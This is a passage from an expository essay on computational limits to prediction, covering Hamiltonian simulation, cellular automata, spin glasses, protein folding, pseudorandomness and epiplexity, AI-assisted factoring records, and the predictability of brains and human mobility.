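A quantum system's Hamiltonian describes its energy and determines how its state changes. Fast-forwarding means simulating the system for a time t in far fewer than t steps. Physicists have proved that no method can fast-forward every system if the computer can learn about the Hamiltonian only through queries that each reveal a little about it.

*Limitations on the simulation of non-sparse Hamiltonians* (2009) describes a proof in which a Hamiltonian encodes a list of N bits. After a time of πN/2, the system's state shows whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Even a quantum computer needs at least N/2 queries to determine this, so it can't simulate the system with far fewer.

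This proof counts queries, but a computer could make many of them at once. *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* (Chia, Chung and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses calculations in which each step needs the result of the previous one. It proves that parallel quantum computers can't fast-forward some Hamiltonians if they can only query them. If the computers have a full description of the Hamiltonian, the result depends on a cryptographic assumption.

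Some systems can be fast-forwarded. If each step multiplies a number by y and keeps the remainder after division by N, repeated squaring reaches the billionth step in about 30 squarings and a few extra multiplications. *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements* (Atia and Aharonov, 2016) uses this idea to construct quantum systems that can be fast-forwarded. It also shows that no general method can fast-forward all physically realisable Hamiltonians by an exponential factor, unless quantum computers can solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

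These theorems concern the hardest cases. *Sustained growth of quantum circuit complexity in many-body Hamiltonian dynamics* (Lee, Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi, 2026) proves a result about typical ones, without assuming any conjecture. The result covers n qubits (two-state quantum systems) on a grid with only short-range interactions. For almost every choice of interaction strengths and nearly all simple, high-temperature starting states, the number of operations needed to prepare the system's state at a typical late time grows exponentially with n. The proof counts the states that circuits with fewer operations can produce and shows that the system spends almost no time near them.

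The theorem applies only at late times and doesn't say how quickly the difficulty grows. It also concerns the whole quantum state. Lee and colleagues show that if a small region has settled into thermal equilibrium at high temperature, its state takes far fewer operations to prepare. Someone who measures only that region could therefore predict the results without simulating the rest of the system.

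### Throwing away detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for similar simplicity in cellular automata. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules and succeeded with 240.

They divided the row into blocks of N cells and calculated what each block would become after N steps, for every possible combination of the block and its two neighbours. Then they looked for a way to label the blocks so that the labels followed a rule of their own. Whenever two sets of three blocks had the same labels, the middle blocks had to have the same label N steps later. They rejected any labelling that failed this test.

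Blocks of four cells can be labeled 0 or 1 in 65,534 ways, not counting the two that give every block the same label. Blocks of five cells can be labeled in more than four billion ways, so the exhaustive search stopped at four. A second search started by giving two blocks the same label, then merged any other labels that had to match as a result.

| Original rule | Cells per block | What the label records | Rule the labels follow |
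|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 2 | Whether the two cells match | Rule 150, which has a shortcut like Rule 90's |
| 146 | 3 | Whether all three cells are 1s | Rule 128, in which blocks of 1s shrink steadily |
| 184, a simple traffic model | 2 | Whether there are 0, 1 or 2 cars | A three-label traffic rule that shows jams |
| 110 | 5 | Whether the cells are 01010 | Rule 0, in which every cell becomes 0 |

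Sometimes the labels discard only details that soon stop affecting the pattern. In Rule 146, for example, some pairs of six-cell blocks lead to the same pattern after a few steps. But the labelling in the table also discards details with lasting effects, since changing a few cells can alter the fine pattern forever, even though the large blocks of 1s still shrink as predicted.

The result for Rule 110 is much weaker than it sounds, because the coarse-grained rule correctly predicts only that the sequence 01010 will disappear. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so it can appear only in the starting row. Other labellings keep more information but simplify the rule only slightly. One, for example, reduces 64 kinds of block to 63.

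*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the fuller account of the experiment, gives a better example. It studies a Turing-complete automaton with 14 possible values per cell and finds four labels that never change. The labels represent three kinds of persistent structure and leave out everything that happens between them. Israeli and Goldenfeld contributed to this result by filling gaps in the automaton's rule with instructions to leave the cell unchanged.

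They failed to coarse-grain Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with 0 and 1 swapped, 16 rules in all. They suspect larger blocks would work. The experiment shows that a system can be irreducible in detail and still have predictable features, but those features may not be the ones a forecaster cares about.

### Magnets with no easy answer

Some physical questions are NP-hard. In the Ising model of a magnet, each atom has a spin sᵢ of +1 or −1, and the energy is

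E = −Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over pairs of interacting atoms. If Jᵢⱼ is positive, the pair has less energy when the spins match, and if it is negative, when they differ. The arrangement with the lowest energy is called the ground state.

If every J is positive, all the spins match in the ground state. But if J is negative for all three pairs in a triangle of atoms, each pair has lower energy when its spins differ, yet at least one pair must match. With many such conflicts, there may be no obvious way to find the arrangement with the lowest total energy. In 1982 Francisco Barahona proved that finding the ground state is NP-hard for three-dimensional grids with mixed interactions. A polynomial-time algorithm exists for flat grids without an external magnetic field.

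A real magnet isn't guaranteed to reach its ground state either. Spin glasses, which are materials with mixed interactions, usually get stuck in an arrangement with somewhat more energy as they cool. Predicting what such a material will do requires knowing where it gets stuck, and simulating that may be much easier than finding the ground state.

### Why almost right can also be hard

If the exact ground state is too hard to find, a nearly optimal arrangement might do. When all interactions are equally strong and favour opposite spins, finding the ground state is the same as Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that guarantees about 87.8 percent of the maximum. Later work showed that guaranteeing more than about 94.1 percent is NP-hard,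 but left open whether a fast method could guarantee a figure between the two.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, would settle it if true. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each point of a network gets one of k colours, and each link has a rule that matches the colours at one end one-to-one with the colours at the other. Checking whether some colouring satisfies every link is easy, because one point's colour determines its neighbours' colours, and so on. But if a few links must fail, the puzzle can be much harder. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some colouring satisfies 99 percent of the links from those in which none satisfies more than 1 percent, and that the same holds for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

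OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. It follows that guaranteeing even 88 percent of the optimum for Max-Cut is NP-hard. For many other optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is also NP-hard. These results rule out fast methods only if P ≠ NP.

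These results also concern guarantees for every possible network. Grids are easier to approximate because each atom interacts only with its neighbours. Suppose all interactions on a three-dimensional grid have the same strength but mixed signs. A forecaster can cut the grid into cubes 20 atoms wide, ignore the links between cubes (one link in 20), and find the best arrangement for each cube separately. Since some arrangement of the whole grid always satisfies at least half the links, the result satisfies at least 90 percent as many links as the best possible arrangement. Solving each cube may take an impractically long time, but the total time grows only in proportion to the size of the grid.

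Finding the lowest energy can also be easier when the interactions are random than in the worst case. In 2018 Andrea Montanari described a fast algorithm for a standard spin glass in which every atom interacts randomly with every other. If a widely believed conjecture about that model is right, the algorithm gets as close as one likes to the lowest energy in nearly every case.

### Why AlphaFold can predict proteins

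A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In an idealised model, the chain is a string of beads, some of which repel water, placed on a cubic grid. The best fold has the most pairs of water-repelling beads next to each other. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding this fold is NP-hard.

Yet in 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers any sequence of beads, including ones designed to encode a difficult puzzle. Natural proteins have to fold to work, and evolution has favoured sequences that fold reliably.

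The real molecule can't be searching through every shape either. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations, but many proteins fold within milliseconds or seconds. They also don't always end up in the shape with the lowest energy, since some can clump into fibres called amyloids that are more stable than their normal working shape.

AlphaFold also uses information that the theorem leaves out. It learned from more than 100,000 known structures, and it compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so these comparisons provide clues about the protein's shape.

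AlphaFold takes a shortcut by predicting a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. A detailed simulation of the atoms typically advances two femtoseconds at a time, so following a protein for a millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. AlphaFold makes its prediction in minutes, which is still slower than the protein itself folds.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts the structures of proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules. Predicting how proteins move is harder. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, can generate thousands of a protein's equilibrium shapes in an hour on a single graphics chip, and it estimates how common each shape is. Its training data included detailed simulations, but it doesn't predict the order in which a protein moves between shapes or how quickly it does so.

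Proteins that switch between two very different folds are a difficult test for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. In 2024 Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues ran several versions of it hundreds of thousands of times on such proteins. The runs produced both folds for 35 percent of the proteins that were probably in its training data, but for only one of the seven that were not.

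## Can a pattern be in the data and still be impossible to find?

Suppose a sealed box sends out 0s and 1s, and an observer knows that it makes them with a standard cipher and a secret 128-bit key. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. Each observed bit rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after 200 bits the chance that any wrong key still fits is less than one in 10²¹. From then on, the data determine every future bit. But finding the key by trying them all at 10¹⁸ keys a second would take about 10¹³ years, nearly a thousand times the age of the universe.

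The observer has enough information, makes no measurement errors and has a question that an algorithm can answer, so the only obstacle is the number of steps the algorithm needs. Solomonoff induction would soon predict the box's output almost without error, because the program that produces it is short.

Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, at 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, could try every 128-bit key in far less than a second. But whoever builds the box can switch to a 256-bit key with almost no extra effort, and the same computer would then need at least 7 × 10¹⁸ years to try every key. As long as no method is much better than trying every key, making the key slightly longer can offset an enormous increase in search speed.

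### Laws that no efficient method can learn

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, equivalently, no polynomial-time method can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. They give the example of JAX, a machine-learning library that makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

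In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn such a generator into a pseudorandom function. If the generator turns 128 bits into 256, the function runs it on the secret key and keeps the left half of the result if the first bit of the input is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then runs the generator on that half, chooses again using the second bit, and so on. A 100-bit input takes only 100 runs, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, each with its own random-looking output. Even an observer who chooses the inputs can't efficiently tell this function from a table filled in by tossing coins.

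If a particle turned left or right at each place according to a function like this, the law would fit on a page and be quick to compute. But physicists who ran as many experiments as they had time for would still have to guess what happens at any place they hadn't tried.

All this assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient method can reverse for more than a negligible share of inputs. If P = NP, there are none, because a fast algorithm could find a key that fits the observed bits. P ≠ NP might not be enough to guarantee them, because it only means that some inputs are hard, while a cipher has to be hard to break with nearly every key. The evidence that any particular cipher is secure is that many experts have tried to break it and failed. An observer may also avoid having to break the cipher, for example by opening the box and reading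 the key.

### Information for an observer with limited time

A million bits from the box have an entropy of only 128 bits, because the key determines them all. To an observer who can't find the key, they might as well be a million coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues define two quantities that take the observer's computing time into account. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

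|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data, given the program's probabilities. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure the observer can learn, and the second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random.

Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A string that repeats 01 forever is low in both. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has nearly the same time-bounded entropy and epiplexity as coin tosses, even though a short, fast program produced it.

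So a deterministic computation can create information for an observer with limited time, by producing results the observer couldn't have worked out in that time. The cipher turns 128 unpredictable bits into a million that such an observer can't predict. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. A reasoner with unlimited computation could have derived from the rules everything AlphaZero learned. None of this contradicts the data-processing inequality, which concerns information about some outside fact and sets no limit on computation.

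The order in which an observer sees data can matter too. Someone who reads two large prime numbers can easily predict their product, but someone who reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. Ordinary entropy is the same in both orders, but time-bounded entropy may differ.

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas by training language models on cellular automata. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They learned Rule 15 quickly, made no progress on Rule 30, and kept improving on Rule 54 as training went on. Rule 30 therefore had high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while Rule 54 had the most epiplexity of the three.

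Rule 30 looked random only because the models had to give the final row without working out the rows in between. An ordinary program that knows the rule can get the answer with 3,072 cell updates, which takes microseconds.

Another experiment, with Rule 54, compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that also worked out intermediate rows. When computing power was scarce, the direct models did better, and they learned more structure as computing power increased. They were probably learning how small patterns move along the row and collide. Past a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. An observer with less computing power may therefore need more concepts than one that can run the law step by step.

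The experiment most like breaking a cipher used four steps of Rule 30 on 32 cells, with h bits of the starting row hidden. The models eventually predicted as well as possible, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if they were in effect testing all 2^h possibilities.

Models can also learn more from data that is harder to predict. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, and others with the final position listed first. Games with the final position first were harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, the models that had learned from those games were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

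All these figures are estimates made with neural networks. The simplest method measures the area between the curve of a model's errors during training and their final level, and usually gives an estimate of epiplexity several times as high as a more rigorous method does. A different kind of learner might find structure in data that these networks treated as noise.

### Phases of matter that nobody can recognise

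Physicists can usually identify a phase of matter, such as a liquid or a magnet, by a simple measurement. For example, they can recognize an ordered magnet by checking whether even distant atoms tend to point the same way. In *Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* (2026, first released October 2025), Schuster, Kufel and colleagues prove that, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, some states belong to a definite phase that no efficient measurement can identify.

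The version for classical physics is easier to follow. It starts with a row of bits that are either all 0s or all 1s, like the atoms in an ordered magnet. It adds an extra random bit for each of them, which doesn't change the phase, and divides the row into patches of ξ bits. It then scrambles each patch with a secret pseudorandom permutation, which replaces every possible pattern of ξ bits with another. Someone who knows the permutations can undo them and see that all the patches agree, but the row looks random to anyone else.

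Without the random bits, each patch would show only two patterns, and an observer who saw many samples would notice. If half the bits are random, a 20-bit patch has 2,048 possible patterns, which is few enough to list, but a 200-bit patch has about 2.5 × 10³⁰, which is too many.

The size ξ corresponds to the state's correlation range, roughly how far apart local details can be and still influence each other. Schuster and colleagues prove that the time needed to recognise the phase grows exponentially with ξ. General methods that take exponential time already exist, and the proof implies that no method can do much better than these in every case.

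The construction for quantum states uses two layers of overlapping patches, arranged like bricks in a wall. With a single layer of separate patches, an observer could distinguish the state from a truly random one by checking whether distant patches are entangled. Each patch gets a pseudorandom unitary, a quantum operation that no efficient test can distinguish from a completely random one. Schuster and colleagues prove that these small operations combine into one that looks random across the whole system. The operations act locally and respect the system's symmetries, so they leave the phase unchanged. Without a record of which operations were used, no efficient quantum computer can then distinguish between states from four different phases.

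The proof assumes that quantum computers can't quickly solve learning with errors, the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from many linear equations, each with a small random error added. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough. In November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some related problems with extra algebraic structure. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a review group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on the unstructured problem, which this proof relies on. Even if someone found one, phases might still be hard to recognise. Ananth, Gulati and Lin (2025), in *On the Limitations of Pseudorandom Unitaries*, note that pseudorandom unitaries can be built from one-way functions in general and might exist even without them.

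Liquids, solids and magnets are still easy to recognise, and Schuster and colleagues ask which property of natural systems explains this. It may be that real particles interact only a few at a time, whereas the scrambled quantum states are the lowest-energy states of systems in which groups of about ξ particles interact at once. Near many phase transitions, physicists expect a magnet's overall magnetisation to shrink only as a power of the correlation range, which would keep it measurable. But nobody has proved that short-range interactions always make phases easy to recognise. The theorem covers only discrete symmetries, such as flipping every spin. Earlier work rules out this kind of shallow scrambling for continuous symmetries.

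### Hidden groups and black holes

Statisticians have found similar gaps in problems that nobody designed to hide anything. Suppose a network has a million members, and a coin toss decides whether each pair of members are friends. The largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else will almost certainly have fewer than 40 members. If someone then secretly makes 100 members all friends with each other, the network's data are enough to identify those 100.

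The secret group is hard to find by counting friends. An ordinary member of the network has about 500,000 friends, give or take 500, and belonging to the group adds only about 50. Known fast methods need a group of roughly 1,000, the square root of the network's size. For smaller groups, one can guess several members and look for people who are friends with all of them, but the time this takes grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size.

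*Information-Computation Gaps in Quantum Learning via Low-Degree Likelihood* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to predict where such gaps occur. Researchers consider every test that is a low-degree polynomial in the data, such as counting friendships or triangles of friends. If they can show that none of these tests works, they predict that no fast algorithm will. Many fast algorithms amount to tests of this kind, and the predictions usually agree with what experts believe, but they aren't proofs. The method wrongly classes some error-free systems of equations as hard, though ordinary elimination solves them quickly.

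Chen and colleagues extend the method to quantum data. One example is a system that has many random interactions and is in thermal equilibrium. For a broad class of measurements, low-degree tests can't distinguish this system from pure noise. But other researchers have shown how to learn such interactions by watching the system change over time, so a different experiment can make the problem easy.

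In 2013 Daniel Harlow and Patrick Hayden used computational difficulty to address a paradox about black holes. Black holes slowly evaporate by giving off radiation. Late in this process, each new particle should be fully entangled with the earlier radiation. But if nothing unusual happens at the black hole's edge, the particle should also be fully entangled with a partner just inside, and quantum mechanics doesn't allow both. An observer who extracted the relevant part of the earlier radiation and then jumped in could apparently see the contradiction.

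Harlow and Hayden argued that the black hole would evaporate before the observer could decode the radiation, even though the radiation would contain all the information. The number of steps needed to decode it seems to grow exponentially with the black hole's entropy, while the evaporation time grows only as a power of the entropy. A black hole with the mass of the Sun evaporates in about 10⁶⁷ years, but its entropy is about 10⁷⁷ bits, so the observer would need something like 2 to the power of 10⁷⁷ steps.

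A fast general decoder for information scrambled by black holes would also solve problems that computer scientists believe are hard even for quantum computers. This is evidence that no such decoder exists, but a real black hole might scramble information in a way that is easier to undo. Jonathan Oppenheim and William Unruh also proposed in 2014 that an observer could do the slow part of the calculation before the black hole forms.

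### Would a superintelligence find better algorithms?

One reply to all these arguments is that a problem may look hard only because people haven't been clever enough. AI systems have recently provided several tests of this.

In October 2026 the news agency AFP reported, in *‘Mixed feelings’*, that people using AI had solved dozens of historical ciphers in a few weeks. One engineer decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. These successes are little evidence that AI can break modern ciphers, because old ciphers usually leave traces of the message. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, but it is easy to solve because the substitutes for common letters are also common and a partly correct key gives partly readable text. With a good modern cipher, a key with one wrong bit gives nonsense.

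Factoring is a better test, because the security of the widely used RSA system depends on how hard it is to split a large number into two primes. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the public record rose from 829 bits, set in 2020, to 862 and then 896 bits in September 2026. Eric Lu set the 862-bit record with the AI agent Devin, and Stephen Weis set the 896-bit record with Claude. Weis (2026) published the two 135-digit factors in *RSA-896*, and anyone can check them with a single multiplication.

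Both records used a known method, the number field sieve. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The standard estimate of the sieve's cost for a number N is

exp(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The table applies this formula, taking Weis's calculation as the starting point.

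| Size of the number | Work compared with 896 bits | Estimated GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 0.15 | 5 |
| 862 bits | 0.39 | 12 |
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |

By this estimate, factoring the 896-bit number took only about seven times as much work as factoring the 829-bit one. That still matters in practice because 1,024-bit keys are now within reach of organisations with many GPUs. But a million GPUs using the same method would take about a million years to factor a 2,048-bit number. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) gives the same estimate of the gap and attributes the records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics.

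Better mathematics can change how quickly the number of steps grows as the number to be factored gets longer. Testing every possible divisor of an 896-bit number could take about 10¹³⁵ steps, whereas the sieve would take about 4 × 10²⁴, according to its formula. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would take fewer still, because its steps grow only as a power of the number of digits, but it needs a larger quantum computer than anyone has built.

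AI has begun to make discoveries of this second kind, such as the new 3-SAT algorithms described in the first section. *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm without human input. But Szeider showed that OpenAI's version is no faster in practice.

Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices has a similar drawback. The number of operations it needs grows much more slowly than for earlier attacks as one measure of the problem's size increases. But CIRG estimates that at the sizes used in current encryption standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and the earlier attacks need far fewer than it does. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack doesn't break these standards. However, CIRG expects someone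 to improve the attack soon.

The strongest evidence for the reply came on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026), in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they are hurrying to replace their own systems by mid-2027. They didn't name the affected schemes or publish the methods. They advise adopting new standards that replace public-key schemes such as RSA, which suggests the weaknesses are in schemes of that type. The estimates in the table could be far too high if one of the secret methods applies to factoring.

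A better reasoner may therefore solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades, and past failed attacks are weaker evidence of security than they used to be. But greater intelligence can't find a fast method that doesn't exist. If one-way functions exist, there are simple patterns that no efficient learner can find, even if many of today's ciphers turn out to be breakable.

AI has also helped to prove that some shortcuts don't exist. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Aaronson describes an AI-generated proof that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of its data than an ordinary computer needs on most random inputs. Shor's algorithm doesn't contradict this, because it relies on a repeating pattern in the numbers it reads. The theorem allows smaller savings, and it applies only to the number of reads, not to calculation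 time.

Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm is the best-known example of a smaller speedup. It can find one item among N in about √N steps, so a quantum computer could find the box's 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps. At a billion steps a second, one machine would take about 500 years. A 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, as many as an ordinary computer needs to try every 128-bit key.

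## How predictable are people and societies?

Nobody has an equation of motion for human behavior, so researchers have had to measure how predictable people are by studying brains, records of daily life and forecasting contests.

### One extra spike

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses called spikes. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) used recordings from the cortex of living rats and found that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 more in the neurons it connects to. If each of those caused another 28, six rounds would produce more spikes than a rat has neurons. Brain activity doesn't grow like this, so inhibition must cancel most of the effect, but the pattern of spikes can still end up different from what it would have been without the extra spike.

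*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a simulation of 3.5 million neurons that was run twice with the same random numbers, but with one spike added in the second run. Within 50 milliseconds, the two runs differed in every area of the simulated cortex.

Average activity is much less sensitive. According to *Between Perfectly Critical and Fully Irregular*, the effect of an extra spike dies out as long as each spike triggers no more than one other on average. For example, if each spike triggers an average of 0.98 others, one extra spike adds about 50 in total, including itself, before the average firing rate returns to normal.

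London and colleagues calculated that the amplified disturbances make a neuron's voltage vary by 2 to 4.5 millivolts, independently of what the animal senses. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in how often neurons fire, not in the exact timing of each spike. If so, the details that are hardest to predict mostly don't affect behaviour.

Newer experiments complicate this. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used light to add a few spikes to single neurons in awake mice. About 15 percent of the neighbouring neurons they recorded then fired more. The response varied a lot from trial to trial, yet a machine-learning program could usually identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015)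 found that some touch-sensitive neurons in mice respond with very little noise, often as little as is mathematically possible.

### Chaotic brains and predictable choices

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence that neurons and small networks can switch between chaotic and orderly behaviour. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeats every two flashes, and above twelve, every four. Above fifteen, the response is chaotic. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit recognises a smell.

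It is less clear whether the whole brain is chaotic. Scalp recordings show clear chaos during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or noise.

In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts argues that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original's activity within a second, because the Lyapunov time is typically less than a second. But a forecast can last for many Lyapunov times if the starting state is known precisely enough. In one network of guinea pig neurons, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds, so knowing the starting state to one part in a million would allow a forecast of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. During a seizure, errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so the same precision would allow 6 to 10 seconds. Even with errors doubling every 0.4 seconds, a one-minute forecast would need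 a precision of about one part in 10⁴⁵, so AI Impacts is roughly right that a copy would not keep matching the original for a minute or longer.

Predicting someone's choice doesn't require predicting the activity of each of their neurons. No one could predict which of a person's neurons will fire in the next minute, but almost any adult asked "What is seven times eight?" will answer 56. Noise affects a choice more when the options are evenly balanced, as when a shopper picks one of two identical tins. Occasionally a tiny cause is enough to change behaviour. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* (Bernardi, Doron and colleagues, 2021) notes that stimulating a single neuron in a rat's cortex can make the rat respond.

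So we can't infer from chaos in neurons how predictable behaviour is. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of behaviour are likely to be inherently unpredictable, but they call the question unsolved. AI Impacts suggests that rules of thumb about people may predict them better than a simulation of their neurons would, just as climate averages predict the weather better than a detailed forecast does far enough ahead.

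### A ceiling for phone users

Another approach is to ignore the brain and calculate a limit from records of what people do. *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) used three months of phone records from 45,000 people. Each call showed the nearest mobile tower, which placed the caller within an area of about 3 km². The study estimated how often the best possible method could name the right tower for the next hour, given the person's past locations.

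Song and colleagues first estimated the entropy of each person's movements. Someone who chose at random among 64 towers would produce 6 bits an hour, but real people repeat themselves. They measured this repetition with a method from file compression. For each hour in the record, they found the shortest sequence of locations starting then that had not appeared before. The more repetitive the record, the longer these sequences are. The entropy per hour is roughly log₂n divided by their average length, where n is the number of hours in the record. Three months is about 2,160 hours, and log₂ of that is about 11, so an average length of 14 hours gives 0.8 bits, which was the typical entropy they found after correcting for gaps in the data.

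The second step used Fano's inequality to turn entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose the best guess is right with probability Π, and the other N − 1 places are all equally likely. The entropy is then

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

where H(Π) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability Π. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, explain that this even spread gives the highest entropy possible for a given Π. Someone whose movements have entropy S therefore can't be more predictable than the Π that solves the equation. With 64 places and Π = 0.93, the two terms are 0.37 and 0.42 bits. Together they come to about 0.8, so the ceiling is about 93 percent.

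The ceiling on prediction accuracy was about the same for people who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres as for those who stayed within ten. Simply guessing a person's most common location for that hour of the week gave the right answer about 70 percent of the time.

### Why the ceiling moves

The 93 percent figure depends on how finely the researcher divides space and time. Suppose someone changes location four times a day. An hourly guess that they will stay where they are is right 20 times out of 24, or 83 percent of the time. In one-minute steps, the same guess is right 99.7 percent of the time, though the person is no more predictable.

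Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, tested this with location data from 604 people in Copenhagen, most of them students. Using hourly steps and squares 1.7 km wide, similar in size to the tower areas, they found an even higher ceiling on predictability than Song and colleagues had. But most of that predictability came from people staying put. The ceiling fell to 71 percent for predicting where a person would go next, ignoring how long the person stayed in each place.

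| What the method has to predict | Data | Estimated ceiling | Accuracy of a simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower area in the next hour | Phone records | 93% | 70% |
| 1.7 km square in the next hour | Copenhagen students | 95.5% | 88% |
| Next place the person goes | Copenhagen students | 71% | 40% |

The estimates can also be wrong. In *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (2019), Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues used the usual method to calculate ceilings of 50, 65 and 43 percent for three sets of location data. Neural networks predicted the same data with accuracies of 72, 72 and 66 percent. Part of the difference could arise if the test data were easier to predict than the rest. But according to *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018), the compression method converges very slowly, so with short records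 it usually overestimates the entropy and sets the ceiling too low. An earlier paper by Kulkarni's group, *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018), adds that cutting a record into short sequences loses long-term patterns, which some neural networks can learn.

Even a correctly calculated ceiling applies only to predictors that use the information it was calculated from. Song and colleagues considered only past locations, so a friend who knows that someone has a flight on Tuesday may predict that person's location better than any method limited to phone records.

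Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) stress in *BER-PEF* that nobody can observe the true ceiling in real data, so it is hard to tell which estimate to trust. They test each method by scrambling the data by increasing amounts and checking whether the estimated ceiling falls as it should. This can expose a bad method, but the estimate still depends on what data the researcher includes and how they represent it.

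### Predicting a child's future

It is much easier to predict where someone will be in an hour than how their life will turn out. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition based on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. For 4,242 families, entrants were given 12,942 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine, including interviews, test scores and observations of the home. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Entrants could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers tested their predictions on the rest.

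The organisers scored valid entries from 160 teams using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 percent smaller than from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries.

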